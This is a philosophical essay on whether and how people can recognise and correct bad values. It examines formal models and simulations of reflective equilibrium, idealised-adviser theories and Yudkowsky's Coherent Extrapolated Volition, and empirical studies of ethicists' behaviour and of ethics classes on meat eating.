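*A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium* (Ellis and McBrayer, 2019) mentions someone who believes that boxers may hit each other but also that it is always wrong to harm another person. She might revise her beliefs in several ways to resolve the conflict.

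- She is surer about boxing than about the principle, so she narrows the principle. It is now wrong to harm people only if they haven't consented.
- This condemns a passer-by who cracks an unconscious man's ribs while restarting his heart. She thinks the passer-by did the right thing, so she adds an exception for saving someone from a worse harm.
- Her principle still permits duels to the death, because both duellists consent. She has never thought about duels before, but she can't accept this. She decides that consent excuses minor injuries and not death or lasting damage.
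- She then reads medical research on brain damage in retired boxers. By her own principle, boxing as it now exists is wrong. She can't think of a good reason to make an exception for it, so she gives up the judgement she was surest of at the start.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, people look for principles that fit their existing judgements and make only minor changes to those judgements. In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant findings from other subjects. Ideally they would consider every plausible principle and argument, though Rawls doubted that anyone could.

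Norman Daniels, who developed wide reflective equilibrium, adds that outside theories need some support independent of the judgments they are used to test. The medical research has this support because doctors did not base their findings on people's opinions about boxing. If a racist accepts a theory of human nature only because it fits his racism, the theory gives his racism no support.

### Scoring a set of moral opinions

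Critics have complained that words such as "equilibrium" are too vague for anyone to say what the method achieves. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered with a formal model of the narrow version. A person in the model has a set of commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The modeller decides beforehand which sentences imply which others. Each combination of commitments and theory then gets a score, Z, from three measures:

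- Account (A) is how well the theory fits the commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and of 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the person hasn't accepted.
- Systematicity (S) is how much the theory implies with how few principles.
- Faithfulness (F) is how much of the starting position survives. There is a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment that the person has dropped or reversed, but none for adding new ones.

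If N is the number of questions the topic contains, the formulas are:

A = 1 − (account penalties ÷ N)²

S = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences the theory implies)²

F = 1 − (faithfulness penalties ÷ N)²

Z = aA + sS + fF

The weights a, s and f add up to 1 and reflect how much each measure matters.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences from a philosophical debate about killing one person to save several:

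- A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a large man in front of the trolley to save the five.
- A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

The fourth sentence is a general principle that implies the first and third and contradicts the second. Suppose someone starts by accepting the first three. With Freivogel's weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the formulas give these scores.

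| Position | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the general principle and treat the three judgements as separate principles | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Adopt the general principle but still accept diverting the trolley | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Adopt the general principle and condemn diverting the trolley | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The third position has the highest score, so the person should change their mind about diverting the trolley. But if systematicity had a weight of only 0.05 and faithfulness had a weight of 0.40, the first position would win, by 0.988 to 0.975. Some critics think reflective equilibrium is too conservative to correct anyone's opinions. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, which earlier philosophers had hardly discussed. Philosophers can use the model to study the effects of different weights, but a person still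 has to decide how much weight to give their own first opinions.

### Where different people end up

In the simulations, a computer finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats until neither changes. The score never falls, but the computer can miss the best combination because it changes either the theory or the commitments at each step, never both. A full equilibrium is a combination that has the highest possible score and in which the commitments match the theory's implications exactly.

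Beisbart and colleagues ran a computer simulation of reflective equilibrium from 500 random starting points on a topic with seven questions. It found a highest-scoring combination of commitments and principles in 95% of runs, and about 71% of all runs ended in full equilibrium. In one of their examples, the starting commitments fitted two incompatible principles equally well, and the program selected one at random. Two people who start with identical opinions could therefore use the method correctly and still end up disagreeing.

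Freivogel tested how often this happens, using 13,000 randomly generated topics with two random sets of starting opinions for each. About half of the 26,000 sets led to at least one full equilibrium. Of those, 77% led to only one, so the starting opinions usually settled the outcome. But when both sets for a topic led to only one equilibrium each, they led to the same one in just 27% of cases.

The method did bring people somewhat closer together. At the start, 7% of pairs had compatible opinions, meaning that someone could hold both sets without contradiction. By the end, 31% did. Part of this increase came from people correcting their own inconsistencies, since someone with inconsistent opinions can't be compatible with anybody. But 17% of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible.

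Freivogel also ran the process from all 2,186 possible starting points on each of 30 topics. On a typical topic, 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different ones. This counts against the criticism that the method lets people keep whatever they started with. But on every topic, each sentence was part of some equilibrium and its negation was part of another, so no opinion, however bad, was ruled out for everyone.

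These figures may be too optimistic. Freivogel chose the weights because they often produced full equilibria, and real moral questions involve far more than seven sentences. On the other hand, the simulated people never talked to each other, and real people who discover they disagree can look for the reason. But that might not be enough. Using a separate model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter found in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) that it was "surprisingly difficult" for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even though every member reached one.

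### Monstrous starting points

Even if everyone reached the same equilibrium, they could all be wrong. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) argue that someone can follow the method perfectly and end up with monstrous views. A man might believe that people are morally required to kill at random. If he is calm, well informed and confident, and has nothing to gain, his belief counts as a considered judgement by Rawls's test. He can then find principles that fit it, remove any inconsistencies and reach equilibrium. Ellis and McBrayer, who call this type of objection "garbage in, garbage out", give the more realistic example of a resolute racist.

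The formal model makes the problem easy to see, because the scores depend on how the sentences are logically related and not on what they mean. Suppose the four sentences are about slavery:

- An owner may make his slaves work without pay.
- An owner must not sell a slave's children away from her.
- An owner may whip a slave who runs away.
- An owner may treat his slaves however he likes.

The fourth sentence again implies the first and third and contradicts the second, so a slaveholder who starts by accepting the first three would get the same scores as before. He would score highest by adopting the fourth sentence and giving up his objection to selling children, his only decent opinion. This would make his values more consistent but worse. If he had started with more decent opinions, and a principle that united them, he might have given up whipping instead. Nothing in the formulas makes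 that improvement more likely than the change for the worse.

### A method that absorbs every dispute

The wide version requires people to consider every reasonable argument, so the slaveholder would have to consider the arguments against slavery. But McPherson argues in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* that the method does not specify which arguments to accept. For example, Joshua Greene has used psychological research to argue that people's objections to harming one person to save several are often emotional reactions that they justify afterwards. If he is right, people should distrust their judgement about pushing the man in front of the trolley. Someone using reflective equilibrium has to consider Greene's argument, but the method does not help her decide whether it succeeds. McPherson concludes that it gives "very little guidance where it is most needed".

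McPherson also objects that the method defers to whatever people are disposed to think. He gives the example of Hapless, who is confident that suffering doesn't matter if it happens on a future Tuesday. She could make her opinions more coherent while keeping this one, and that would seem rational to her. Or she could switch to a sensible view of suffering for no reason that makes sense to her. This would correct her mistake, but it would seem to her like an alarming conversion. In the same way, a person with bad values may see no reason to adopt better ones.

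The order in which people consider arguments may also affect what they conclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment by Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, in which professional philosophers judged moral cases differently depending on the order in which they read them. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Someone who knows about this effect can reread the cases in a different order, but no one can repeat a lifetime of reading and argument in a different order.

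The philosopher T. M. Scanlon accepts most of the charge that the method is empty, but he denies that it is completely empty, because it forbids people to treat any class of judgements as justified in advance or to leave any class out. People can't use this rule to decide whether suffering or loyalty matters more. But a method that settled this would already contain a moral view, and people would need some way to judge whether that view was correct. McPherson is therefore right that reflective equilibrium doesn't supply the standard people need, although it is hard to see how any neutral method could.

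### Widening what a person considers

Carl Knight, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, defends a more demanding version of the method in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*. He begins by dropping Rawls's rule that excludes judgements in which people have little confidence. Suppose one principle matches ten judgements that a person holds hesitantly, and a rival matches only one, held with complete confidence. Under Rawls's rule, the ten judgements are excluded and the rival wins. Knight thinks that the ten together might outweigh the one, and that the person should reflect on all of them to find out.

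Including hesitant opinions could matter a great deal to people with bad values, because their better opinions may be the hesitant ones. In the encyclopedia, Knight describes someone with far-right views who is somewhat attracted to equality and liberty but has little confidence in either. Rawls's rule would remove these opinions before the person had looked for principles to support them. Huckleberry Finn is a harder case, because he would have to put his feeling for Jim into words before he could use the method.

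Knight also wants people to study the moral opinions of others, including people in other societies, and to look for experiences that offset the biases of their upbringing. His example is a white middle-class man who watches a film about the lives and opinions of black working-class women. The film contains no philosophical argument, but neither did most of the experiences that shaped his opinions. Following Michael DePaul, Knight calls this version radical because people may end up rejecting their initial opinions entirely instead of refining them.

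This improves considerably on the method that Kelly and McGrath's killer follows. If the resolute racist has talked only to people who agree with him, he has not finished the process, and others can point this out. But Knight asks people to compensate for the biases they can detect, and leaves the final decision to each individual. The racist may think that his upbringing taught him the truth and that everyone else is biased. Radical revision can also make values worse as well as better, since a decent person who reads widely might come to admire cruelty.

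### Trusting or screening the starting judgements

Ellis and McBrayer defend the starting judgements themselves. They argue that people may reasonably trust how things seem to them unless they have a reason to doubt it. Someone who remembers parking her car in the garage should believe it is there, even though she might be wrong. Moral judgements likewise start with some credibility, and when two of them conflict, the person should keep the one that seems more clearly true. For example, someone who is certain that it is always wrong to harm a child has to give up the belief that it was right to drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

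This reply shows that people are entitled to start from their own opinions because they have nowhere else to start, but not that those opinions are likely to be true. Nobody can check a basic moral judgement as directly as the car's owner can check the garage. The racist's opinions also seem true to him, so he would be entitled to start from them too. How strongly an opinion seems true is a doubtful guide to whether it is true, given that many people in the Swedish choice-blindness survey defended opinions they had never given.

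Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject the alternative of excluding monstrous judgements before the process begins. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, whoever did the screening would need moral standards, and those standards might be wrong. Defenders would rather examine a suspect judgement alongside all the relevant arguments. History supports them. A committee of respectable Missourians screening moral opinions for monstrousness in 1840 would probably have excluded the opinion that slaves had a right to run away.

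Even Rawls's mild screening can do harm, because his rule against judging when one stands to gain would disqualify enslaved people from judging slavery. Kelly and McGrath, McPherson and Ellis and McBrayer all raise objections of this kind. Knight does exclude judgements that rest on logical or factual errors, which is easier to defend because people can often identify such errors without taking a moral position.

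The argument against screening is convincing, but it doesn't answer the original objection. Knight compares the committed killer to a scientist who believes in creationism so firmly that following proper procedure never leads him to a reasonable conclusion. Knight thinks neither case discredits the procedure. But other scientists can usually show the creationist is wrong by pointing to fossils, whereas people who argue with the killer can appeal only to more moral judgements. Scanlon concedes that a person may search for equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles. If so, someone who has reached equilibrium still has to ask whether their values are good.

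### Which mistakes the method can correct

A landlord who refuses black tenants might have several mistaken opinions, and reflective equilibrium would help with some of them more than others.

He might say that he chooses tenants by their references, and then notice that he has turned away a black applicant with excellent ones. The method would require him to resolve this inconsistency. He might also believe that owners may refuse anyone they dislike, without noticing that this would allow a hotel to turn away his own family. Looking for principles brings out implications of this kind, as it did with duels. Or he might believe that black tenants pay their rent late. In the wide version, he would have to look at the payment records, and might find that these tenants pay as promptly as anyone else.

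Each discovery gives him a reason to change something, but he may not change the right thing. He could decide that references don't matter much, that it is acceptable for hotels to turn his family away, and that he would not want black tenants however promptly they paid. He would then have corrected his inconsistency, his missed implication and his factual mistake, but he would still be a racist. If his prejudice depended on the belief about late rent, though, the records might be enough to end it.

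The method therefore works best on people whose bad values conflict with something else they believe or care about, like the Missourians who disliked seeing families separated. Himmler may have had no such conflict. If so, reflective equilibrium would have given him no reason to change his values.

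## Would a better-informed version of oneself be a better judge?

People whose bad values fit together may find nothing in their present beliefs that would lead them to change, but they might want something different if they knew more. Idealising subjectivists therefore judge what is good for a person by what an idealised version of that person would want, such as one who is fully informed or has thought more carefully. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the proposal to John Stuart Mill, who thought the best judge between two options was someone fully acquainted with both.

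Sobel gives two cases in which a person's actual desires are a poor guide to their own good. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Someone else has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if they tried it. Better information would bring both people's desires closer to what would benefit them.

### Three kinds of improvement

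In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a process in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts without pressure from anyone else. The woman might think again and again about the quarrels she and her sweetheart would have and the different lives they want. If her wish to marry him faded, Brandt would say the wish had been irrational and the marriage would not be good for her.

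Peter Railton instead treats the better-informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what a fully informed version of them would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

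The better-informed self's role as an adviser matters because what an informed person wants for herself may not suit an uninformed one. A student who already knew everything would not need lessons, but she could still want her actual self to take some.

Lewis's theory also appeals to ideal conditions, but it emphasises imagination. His idealised person must imagine fully and accurately what an option would be like, which may not require knowing every fact. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example that fits this version. Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but he is inclined to spend it on a grand piano. If he vividly imagined what saving those lives would mean, he would want to give the money away. Lewis thinks that valuing something means desiring to desire it, so Denny might value the donation more even while he still craves the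 piano.

All three accounts leave some strange values uncorrected. Sobel mentions the cases critics usually raise in *How to be a Subjectivist* (2017), such as a person who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, or one who doesn't mind the prospect of future agony. Either might feel the same after learning everything relevant. A subjectivist can't rule this out by stipulating that an idealised self wants worthwhile things, because the theory would then depend on a separate standard of what is worthwhile.

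Sobel thinks subjectivism is most convincing about matters of taste, where it seems obvious that chocolate ice cream is better for someone because they like it more. He accepts that people's attitudes are not a plausible basis for morality. This limits the moral guidance a cruel person could get from an idealised version of himself. After learning exactly how his victims feel, he might enjoy hurting them even more.

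### Fitting every life into one mind

To rank all the lives a person could lead, an idealised self would have to know what each would be like. In the 1990s Sobel, Connie Rosati and others argued that no single mind could do this. Sobel's example is a first kiss. A person's first kiss could go many ways, but an adviser who had experienced one could not experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone.

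An adviser might try to avoid this problem by living each life in turn, forgetting it before the next began, and recovering all the memories at the end. But the adviser would then remember a first kiss alongside a thousand others, and it is unclear whether the memory would reproduce how the kiss felt at the time or only how it seems in retrospect.

Rosati objects that a person may need a different personality to appreciate some lives from the inside. A timid man might need to become bold to appreciate a life of dangerous exploration, but stay timid to appreciate a quiet one. An adviser who stayed timid would misjudge the exploration, while a bold one would have different preferences, and the timid man could reasonably ask why those should settle what is good for him. Sobel also raised the possibility that an adviser with vastly more knowledge would see an ordinary human life as we see life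 with severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

Some subjectivists reply that nobody needs to hold all these lives in mind together. As Sobel explains, they would measure how strong a person's desires were in each life and how far that life satisfied them, then compare the results. But this requires a common scale for the strength of desires in very different lives. It is hard to say whether a contented monk wants silence more than an explorer wants to reach the Pole, even if the same man could become either.

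The objection is most damaging to a theory meant to rank every possible life. The woman deciding whether to marry needs to compare only a few lives, and an adviser might know enough about them to warn her. But marriage could change what she cares about, as parenthood can, and the adviser would then have to decide whether her outlook before or after the change should count.

### Enoch's challenge

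Subjectivists believe that desires make things good for people. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why they should then want to improve anyone's desires. He compares idealising the self to maintaining a watch. A person who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a failing watch would be right by definition, and there would be no reason to repair it. By the same reasoning, subjectivists should be content with the desires people already have.

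Defenders of idealisation could answer that idealised desires give more believable results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he thinks a theory needs other support, since anyone can keep adjusting a theory until it matches what they already believe. Lewis answers that people already reason this way, for instance by trying to imagine an option more fully when they are unsure about it. Enoch replies that they do so because they think, rightly or wrongly, that they are finding out about something independent of their own reactions.

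He makes an exception for subjectivists who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value. They can keep the useful parts of how people now reason, such as imagining options fully, and drop the belief in independent facts. This exception is large because, as Sobel points out, many of the best-known subjectivists had presented their theories as revisions of this kind.

Sobel's main reply is that a desire based on a mistake is, in one sense, not a desire for the thing as it really is. The woman wants the marriage she imagines, which is not available. People need information to make sure that their desires concern the real options, whether or not there is an independent fact about how good those options are.

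Sobel illustrates this with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organisers might clean the taster's palate between flavours and change the serving order to show the taster what each flavour is like, which is a fact about the ice cream and the taster's experience. The taster's own liking then determines the result, so the organisers don't need to believe that one flavour deserves to win. Sobel adds that people rarely find their better-informed desires alien. For example, visitors to a town gladly ask the locals where to eat.

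Enoch pressed the objection again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel seems to have given subjectivists a good reason to add information, but that reason doesn't support every improvement philosophers have proposed. Suppose a man knows exactly how a quarrel with his brother would go. When he is angry he wants to have it, but when he is calm he doesn't. He isn't mistaken about the quarrel in either state. A subjectivist who sides with the calm man therefore needs another reason, and if that reason is that calm people judge better, Enoch can ask what they are judging. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how many different purposes idealisation can serve in a subjectivist theory.

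Moral realists can answer Enoch easily, because they believe there is a truth for an idealised self to discover. But nothing guarantees that the idealised self would discover it. A version of Himmler with perfect knowledge of biology and history might still lack whatever it takes to see that his victims mattered.

### Extending the idea to everyone

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied the idea to all of humanity. Yudkowsky was asking what aim a vastly intelligent machine should have. He did not trust any programmer, including himself, to write down the right moral principles, since people might one day be horrified by something they now consider normal, as they came to be horrified by slavery. He suggested that the machine work out what people would want under better conditions and start from that.

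Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what a person would want if they were not making certain mistakes. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B. The machine would predict people's volitions by modeling four hypothetical changes in those people.

1. People know more. Fred finds out where the diamond is and asks for box B.
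2. They think faster, or better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with a complicated system of ropes and sticks spends another week on the problem and sees a simpler way.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is protecting others, although his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count it as part of Fred's volition.
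4. They have "grown up farther together". The machine predicts how people would change by living and arguing with one another, because nobody's values develop in isolation.

People's wishes would also determine the method. For example, before counting one of Fred's desires, the machine would check whether Fred would want it counted.

Yudkowsky describes three things that can make a volition hard to establish. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when a person could develop in several directions. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Fred would accept at once that he wants box B, but he might find the wishes of a much more intelligent Fred incomprehensible.

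The machine would act only where people's volitions agreed strongly enough. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not encouraging them to fill their lives with cheesecake. If the machine found humanity's volition too chaotic to predict, it should shut down safely.

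He declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it. He had described both a pleasant world to live in and a first step towards deciding what world people want, and he now thought only the first step belonged in the design. People might use that step to replace the whole scheme with something else.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains that ideal-adviser theories are accounts of what is good, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a practical way to approximate it. Enoch's challenge therefore threatens his approach less. He only needs to show that following an extrapolated wish would be better than following the wishes people have now or the principles a programmer happens to favour, not that the extrapolated wish makes anything good.

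However, his proposal depends heavily on human values converging. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that they don't as one of the proposal's main problems. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler, 2016) raises the same problem for theories that base morality on the preferences of a community of idealised advisers. If the advisers still rank the options differently, somebody has to decide how to combine their rankings. Simulated people who used reflective equilibrium often ended up with different views, and real people might too.

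Yudkowsky would leave options open where people diverge. This is cautious, but it means that his method would give the least guidance on the questions where people most need help. Giving extra weight to strong and settled wishes is also risky, because fanatics have very strong and settled wishes. He would presumably hope that fanatics would soften if they knew more and grew up among other people, but his method can't guarantee this.

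### Circularity, indeterminacy and passivity

Idealising subjectivism was long Carlsmith's best guess about what makes things valuable, but he came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard, for three reasons.

A person choosing which improvements count faces a problem of circularity. They could rely on their present attitudes, such as trusting calm reflection more than passion. But those attitudes may conflict, and using them to define the standard puts them beyond criticism. If they rely on their idealised attitudes instead, they must already know which improvements are ideal. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about which voting procedure to use that it should use the best one.

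Requiring the improved self to approve of how it came about doesn't help much, because someone brainwashed into caring only about making paperclips could sincerely say that the brainwashing had helped them see what matters.

A person may have many idealised selves who want different things, a problem called indeterminacy. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. A fully informed version of her would presumably have read it, but she can't tell whether the novel would have enlightened or corrupted that version. Its effect might also depend on what she had read beforehand.

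Full information could make her even less like her present self. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. This being can't explain to the present Carlsmith why the patterns appeal to it, but insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether to trust it, and under subjectivism there is no independent truth he can check its claim against.

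He uses "passivity" to mean treating one's values as something to look up. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. If she then gets all the information and asks what to do, the answer is whatever she would do in exactly her situation. That gives her no guidance, so at some point she has to decide.

Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values. They can treat their possible selves as advisers and give some of them great weight, but no adviser has authority until a person grants it. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self and the parts of him that produced it.

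Some choices can still be better than others. Carlsmith thinks that his plausible idealised selves would agree on some things, such as not torturing cats, and that it would be a mistake to ignore them. But he admits that he has not worked out how a choice that creates a value can be more than arbitrary.

If people may reject an idealised self, as Carlsmith allows, then a racist may disown a future self who has stopped being racist, just as a decent man may disown a future Voldemort. A realist would say that one of them is right and the other wrong, but Carlsmith, who rejects realism, can say only that each is wrong by some standards and not by others. To the extent that people create their values, there is no correct answer for them to identify reliably.

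### Guessing what an idealised self would want

Even if an idealised self is the right standard, nobody can consult one. People have to guess how it would judge their values, using the knowledge, imagination and prejudices they have now. Sobel notes that critics of full-information theories often complain that it seems impossible to know much about what a highly idealised person would want.

It is sometimes easy to guess what a better-informed version of a person would want. Fred lacks one specific fact, which would not change his wish for a diamond but would make him change his request as soon as he heard it. Often a person can get the missing information and check, for example by tasting pineapple, or can ask someone with similar tastes. Judging is also easier when different improvements lead to the same verdict. If calmer, kinder and better-informed versions of Fred would all be against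 killing Steve, he does not need to decide which of them to trust.

Guessing what a better-informed version of oneself would want becomes harder as the imagined improvement changes more of what the person cares about. A long prediction can go wrong at any step, so small doubts add up, as they do across a society's many moral questions. Yudkowsky advises people who want to help a friend not to go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, partly because people are too eager to interfere in other people's lives. The same caution seems sensible for guesses about oneself, although a person can't rely on a friend's protests to show that the guess has gone too far.

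The most serious difficulty is that people imagine a better self by using the values they are trying to check. Someone who fits the facts to their moral views, as Liu and Ditto's participants did, will probably expect more information to support those views, and will picture an idealised self who holds the same opinions with better arguments. Huckleberry Finn, for example, would have said that a better boy would hand Jim over to his owner.

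## What helps people see that a value of theirs is bad?

A good test of a remedy for bad values is whether people come to value different things or act differently, and whether the change is for the better. A feeling of insight is a poor test, because someone might come home from a retreat convinced that they have seen through their old values, and then live exactly as before. People can also improve without that feeling. Huckleberry Finn treats Jim better after weeks with him on the raft, although he never concludes that slavery is wrong. Researchers can measure such changes fairly well, but they need a separate standard to judge whether a change is an improvement.

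### Wanting to improve

People are unlikely to look for faults in their values unless they want to be better. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one, and put similar questions to 958 people who knew them well. Both groups wanted less change in traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This was still true after Sun and Goodwin controlled for participants' current scores on each trait.

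*When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020) reports that in one group, 48% of participants put becoming less anxious among their three main goals, and 44% chose becoming less depressed. Only 9% chose becoming more compassionate, and 3% chose becoming more moral in general.

The participants were psychology undergraduates, as Schwitzgebel mentions in *I'm Morally Good Enough Already, Thanks!* (2019), and older people might answer differently. Their priorities may also be sensible, since a student with depression has good reason to deal with the depression first. The question about general morality measured only how much participants wanted to live up to their own standards, so someone in a criminal gang who wanted to be more moral might resolve to be more loyal to the gang.

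Sun and Jonathan Berman later looked for the reasons people put other improvements ahead of moral ones, in studies of nearly 1,000 people in the UK. According to *What's In It for Me?*, participants neglected moral traits because they believed that they were already highly moral and that other improvements would do more for their happiness and their goals, not because they thought moral traits were harder to change. In London Business School's *What's in it for me?*, Berman says that people think it is very bad to fall below a certain moral level but feel no obligation to rise above it. Planning to become better also means admitting that one isn't good enough yet. In a review of research on morality and the self, Leach and Iyer describe this as a direct challenge to people's wish to think well of themselves.

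If this is right, a man who hears that his ambition is hurting his family may be slower to act than one who hears that it is making him miserable.

### Judging oneself and others together

People who think they are good enough might reconsider if they had to judge themselves as they judge others. Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025), in *People are More Skeptical of Others’ Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own*, studied public generosity, which observers often dismiss as an attempt to look good. In two experiments, some participants imagined being generous in public and predicted how others would see them, while other participants judged someone else who did the same thing. The first group expected to be seen as more principled and less concerned with reputation than the second group judged the other person to be.

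In a further experiment, 250 people answered both sets of questions, and the difference disappeared. On average, they rated another person's public generosity 5.16 for moral goodness and expected their own to get the same rating. Private generosity scored about 6.2 in both cases.

Law and colleagues can't tell whether participants became harsher on themselves or kinder to others, and all the good deeds were imaginary. Comparing oneself with others also doesn't always prevent self-flattery. Tappin and McKay's participants rated both themselves and the average person, and still rated themselves as much more honest. The results may differ because Law's participants compared identical acts, whereas everyone can interpret "honest" in their own way. If so, a person would learn more from asking "What would I think of a colleague who did this?" than from asking "Am I as honest as my colleagues?"

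Even then, the comparison only exposes a double standard. A landlord who refuses black tenants may heartily approve when other landlords do it too.

Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, tried to correct a different kind of unfairness. People think better of a wrongdoer's character when they themselves benefit from the wrongdoing. A football fan, for example, might think well of a referee who wrongly gives his team a goal. In a study of 668 people, teaching them about this bias eliminated it. Holding people accountable for their judgements made no difference in three studies of 2,239 people in total. Similarly, having to justify their answers did not make Americans less partisan about the pandemic.

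Lu and colleagues suspect that accountability is especially weak when no outsider checks the judgements and nothing depends on them. But in their last study, of 641 people, they found no evidence that education and accountability together reduced the bias, so education's success in the first study may be hard to repeat. People who have just had a lesson about a bias can also guess what the researchers hope to see, and nobody knows whether the lesson would still work a month later, with a real benefit at stake.

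### What ethicists believe and do

Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust found that ethics professors did not behave better than other professors on any of the main measures, and overall did not behave worse. One might expect ethicists to behave unusually well if studying ethics cured people of bad values. The many kinds of behaviour compared, which Schwitzgebel (2015) lists in *The Moral Lives of Ethicists*, included voting, giving blood, phoning one's mother, answering students' emails, stealing library books and, in 1930s Germany, joining the Nazi party.

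In a survey of professors in five American states, ethicists held stricter opinions than the other professors. Sixty percent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other subjects. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, about the same as everyone else. Ethicists also thought a typical professor should give 7% of their income to charity, while the other groups said 5%. The ethicists reported giving 4%, as did professors outside philosophy.

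An ethicist who condemns eating meat but still eats it desires meat but doesn't value eating it. So some ethicists may have given up a bad value while keeping the behaviour. However, the survey can't show that studying ethics changed their opinions, because people who already disapproved of eating meat may have been more likely to become ethicists. It also can't show how they would have behaved if they hadn't studied ethics.

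Schwitzgebel suggests that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. He imagines an ethicist who teaches that eating meat is wrong but orders a cheeseburger, because nearly everyone else in the cafeteria is eating meat and she doesn't want to be a saint. If someone like her learned that a common practice was wrong, she would think less of everyone, including herself, but continue the practice.

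He also thinks that philosophical reflection improves some people and gives others better excuses, so the effects cancel out. This is plausible, since reflective equilibrium can make values better or worse. But the averages would look the same if reflection had no effect on anyone.

### A class on eating meat

People who choose to study ethics may already differ from those who don't. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving different lessons to students on the same course. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, did this with 1,143 philosophy students at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, and discussed it in a 50-minute class. The rest read and discussed an article by Peter Singer arguing that people should give money to charity instead of spending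 it on luxuries. Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected the first group to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because of his findings about ethicists.

In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students and focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks and drinks. Among students who had studied meat, the share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% after the class, as Singer and Cokelet had expected. It stayed at 52% among students who had studied charity.

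Two other results were less encouraging. The researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and only 10% of those who used them chose a meatless item, whichever class they had taken. Only a third of the vouchers were used, though, so this test could have missed a small effect. Students who took the class on charity were no more critical of luxuries than the other group, and were less inclined to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on them. The result for meat therefore doesn't show that ethics classes generally change how students live.

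All the teachers of the first classes on meat ethics were vegetarians, and many of their students had watched part of an optional film about factory farms. Either the teachers or the film might have explained the change. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), the same researchers used mostly non-vegetarian teachers and showed the film in only half of the classes. They had receipts for 113 students who took the classes and 226 who did not.

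| Share of all purchases that contained meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No class on meat | 31% | 30% |
| Reading and discussion | 30% | 25% |
| Reading, discussion and film | 30% | 21% |

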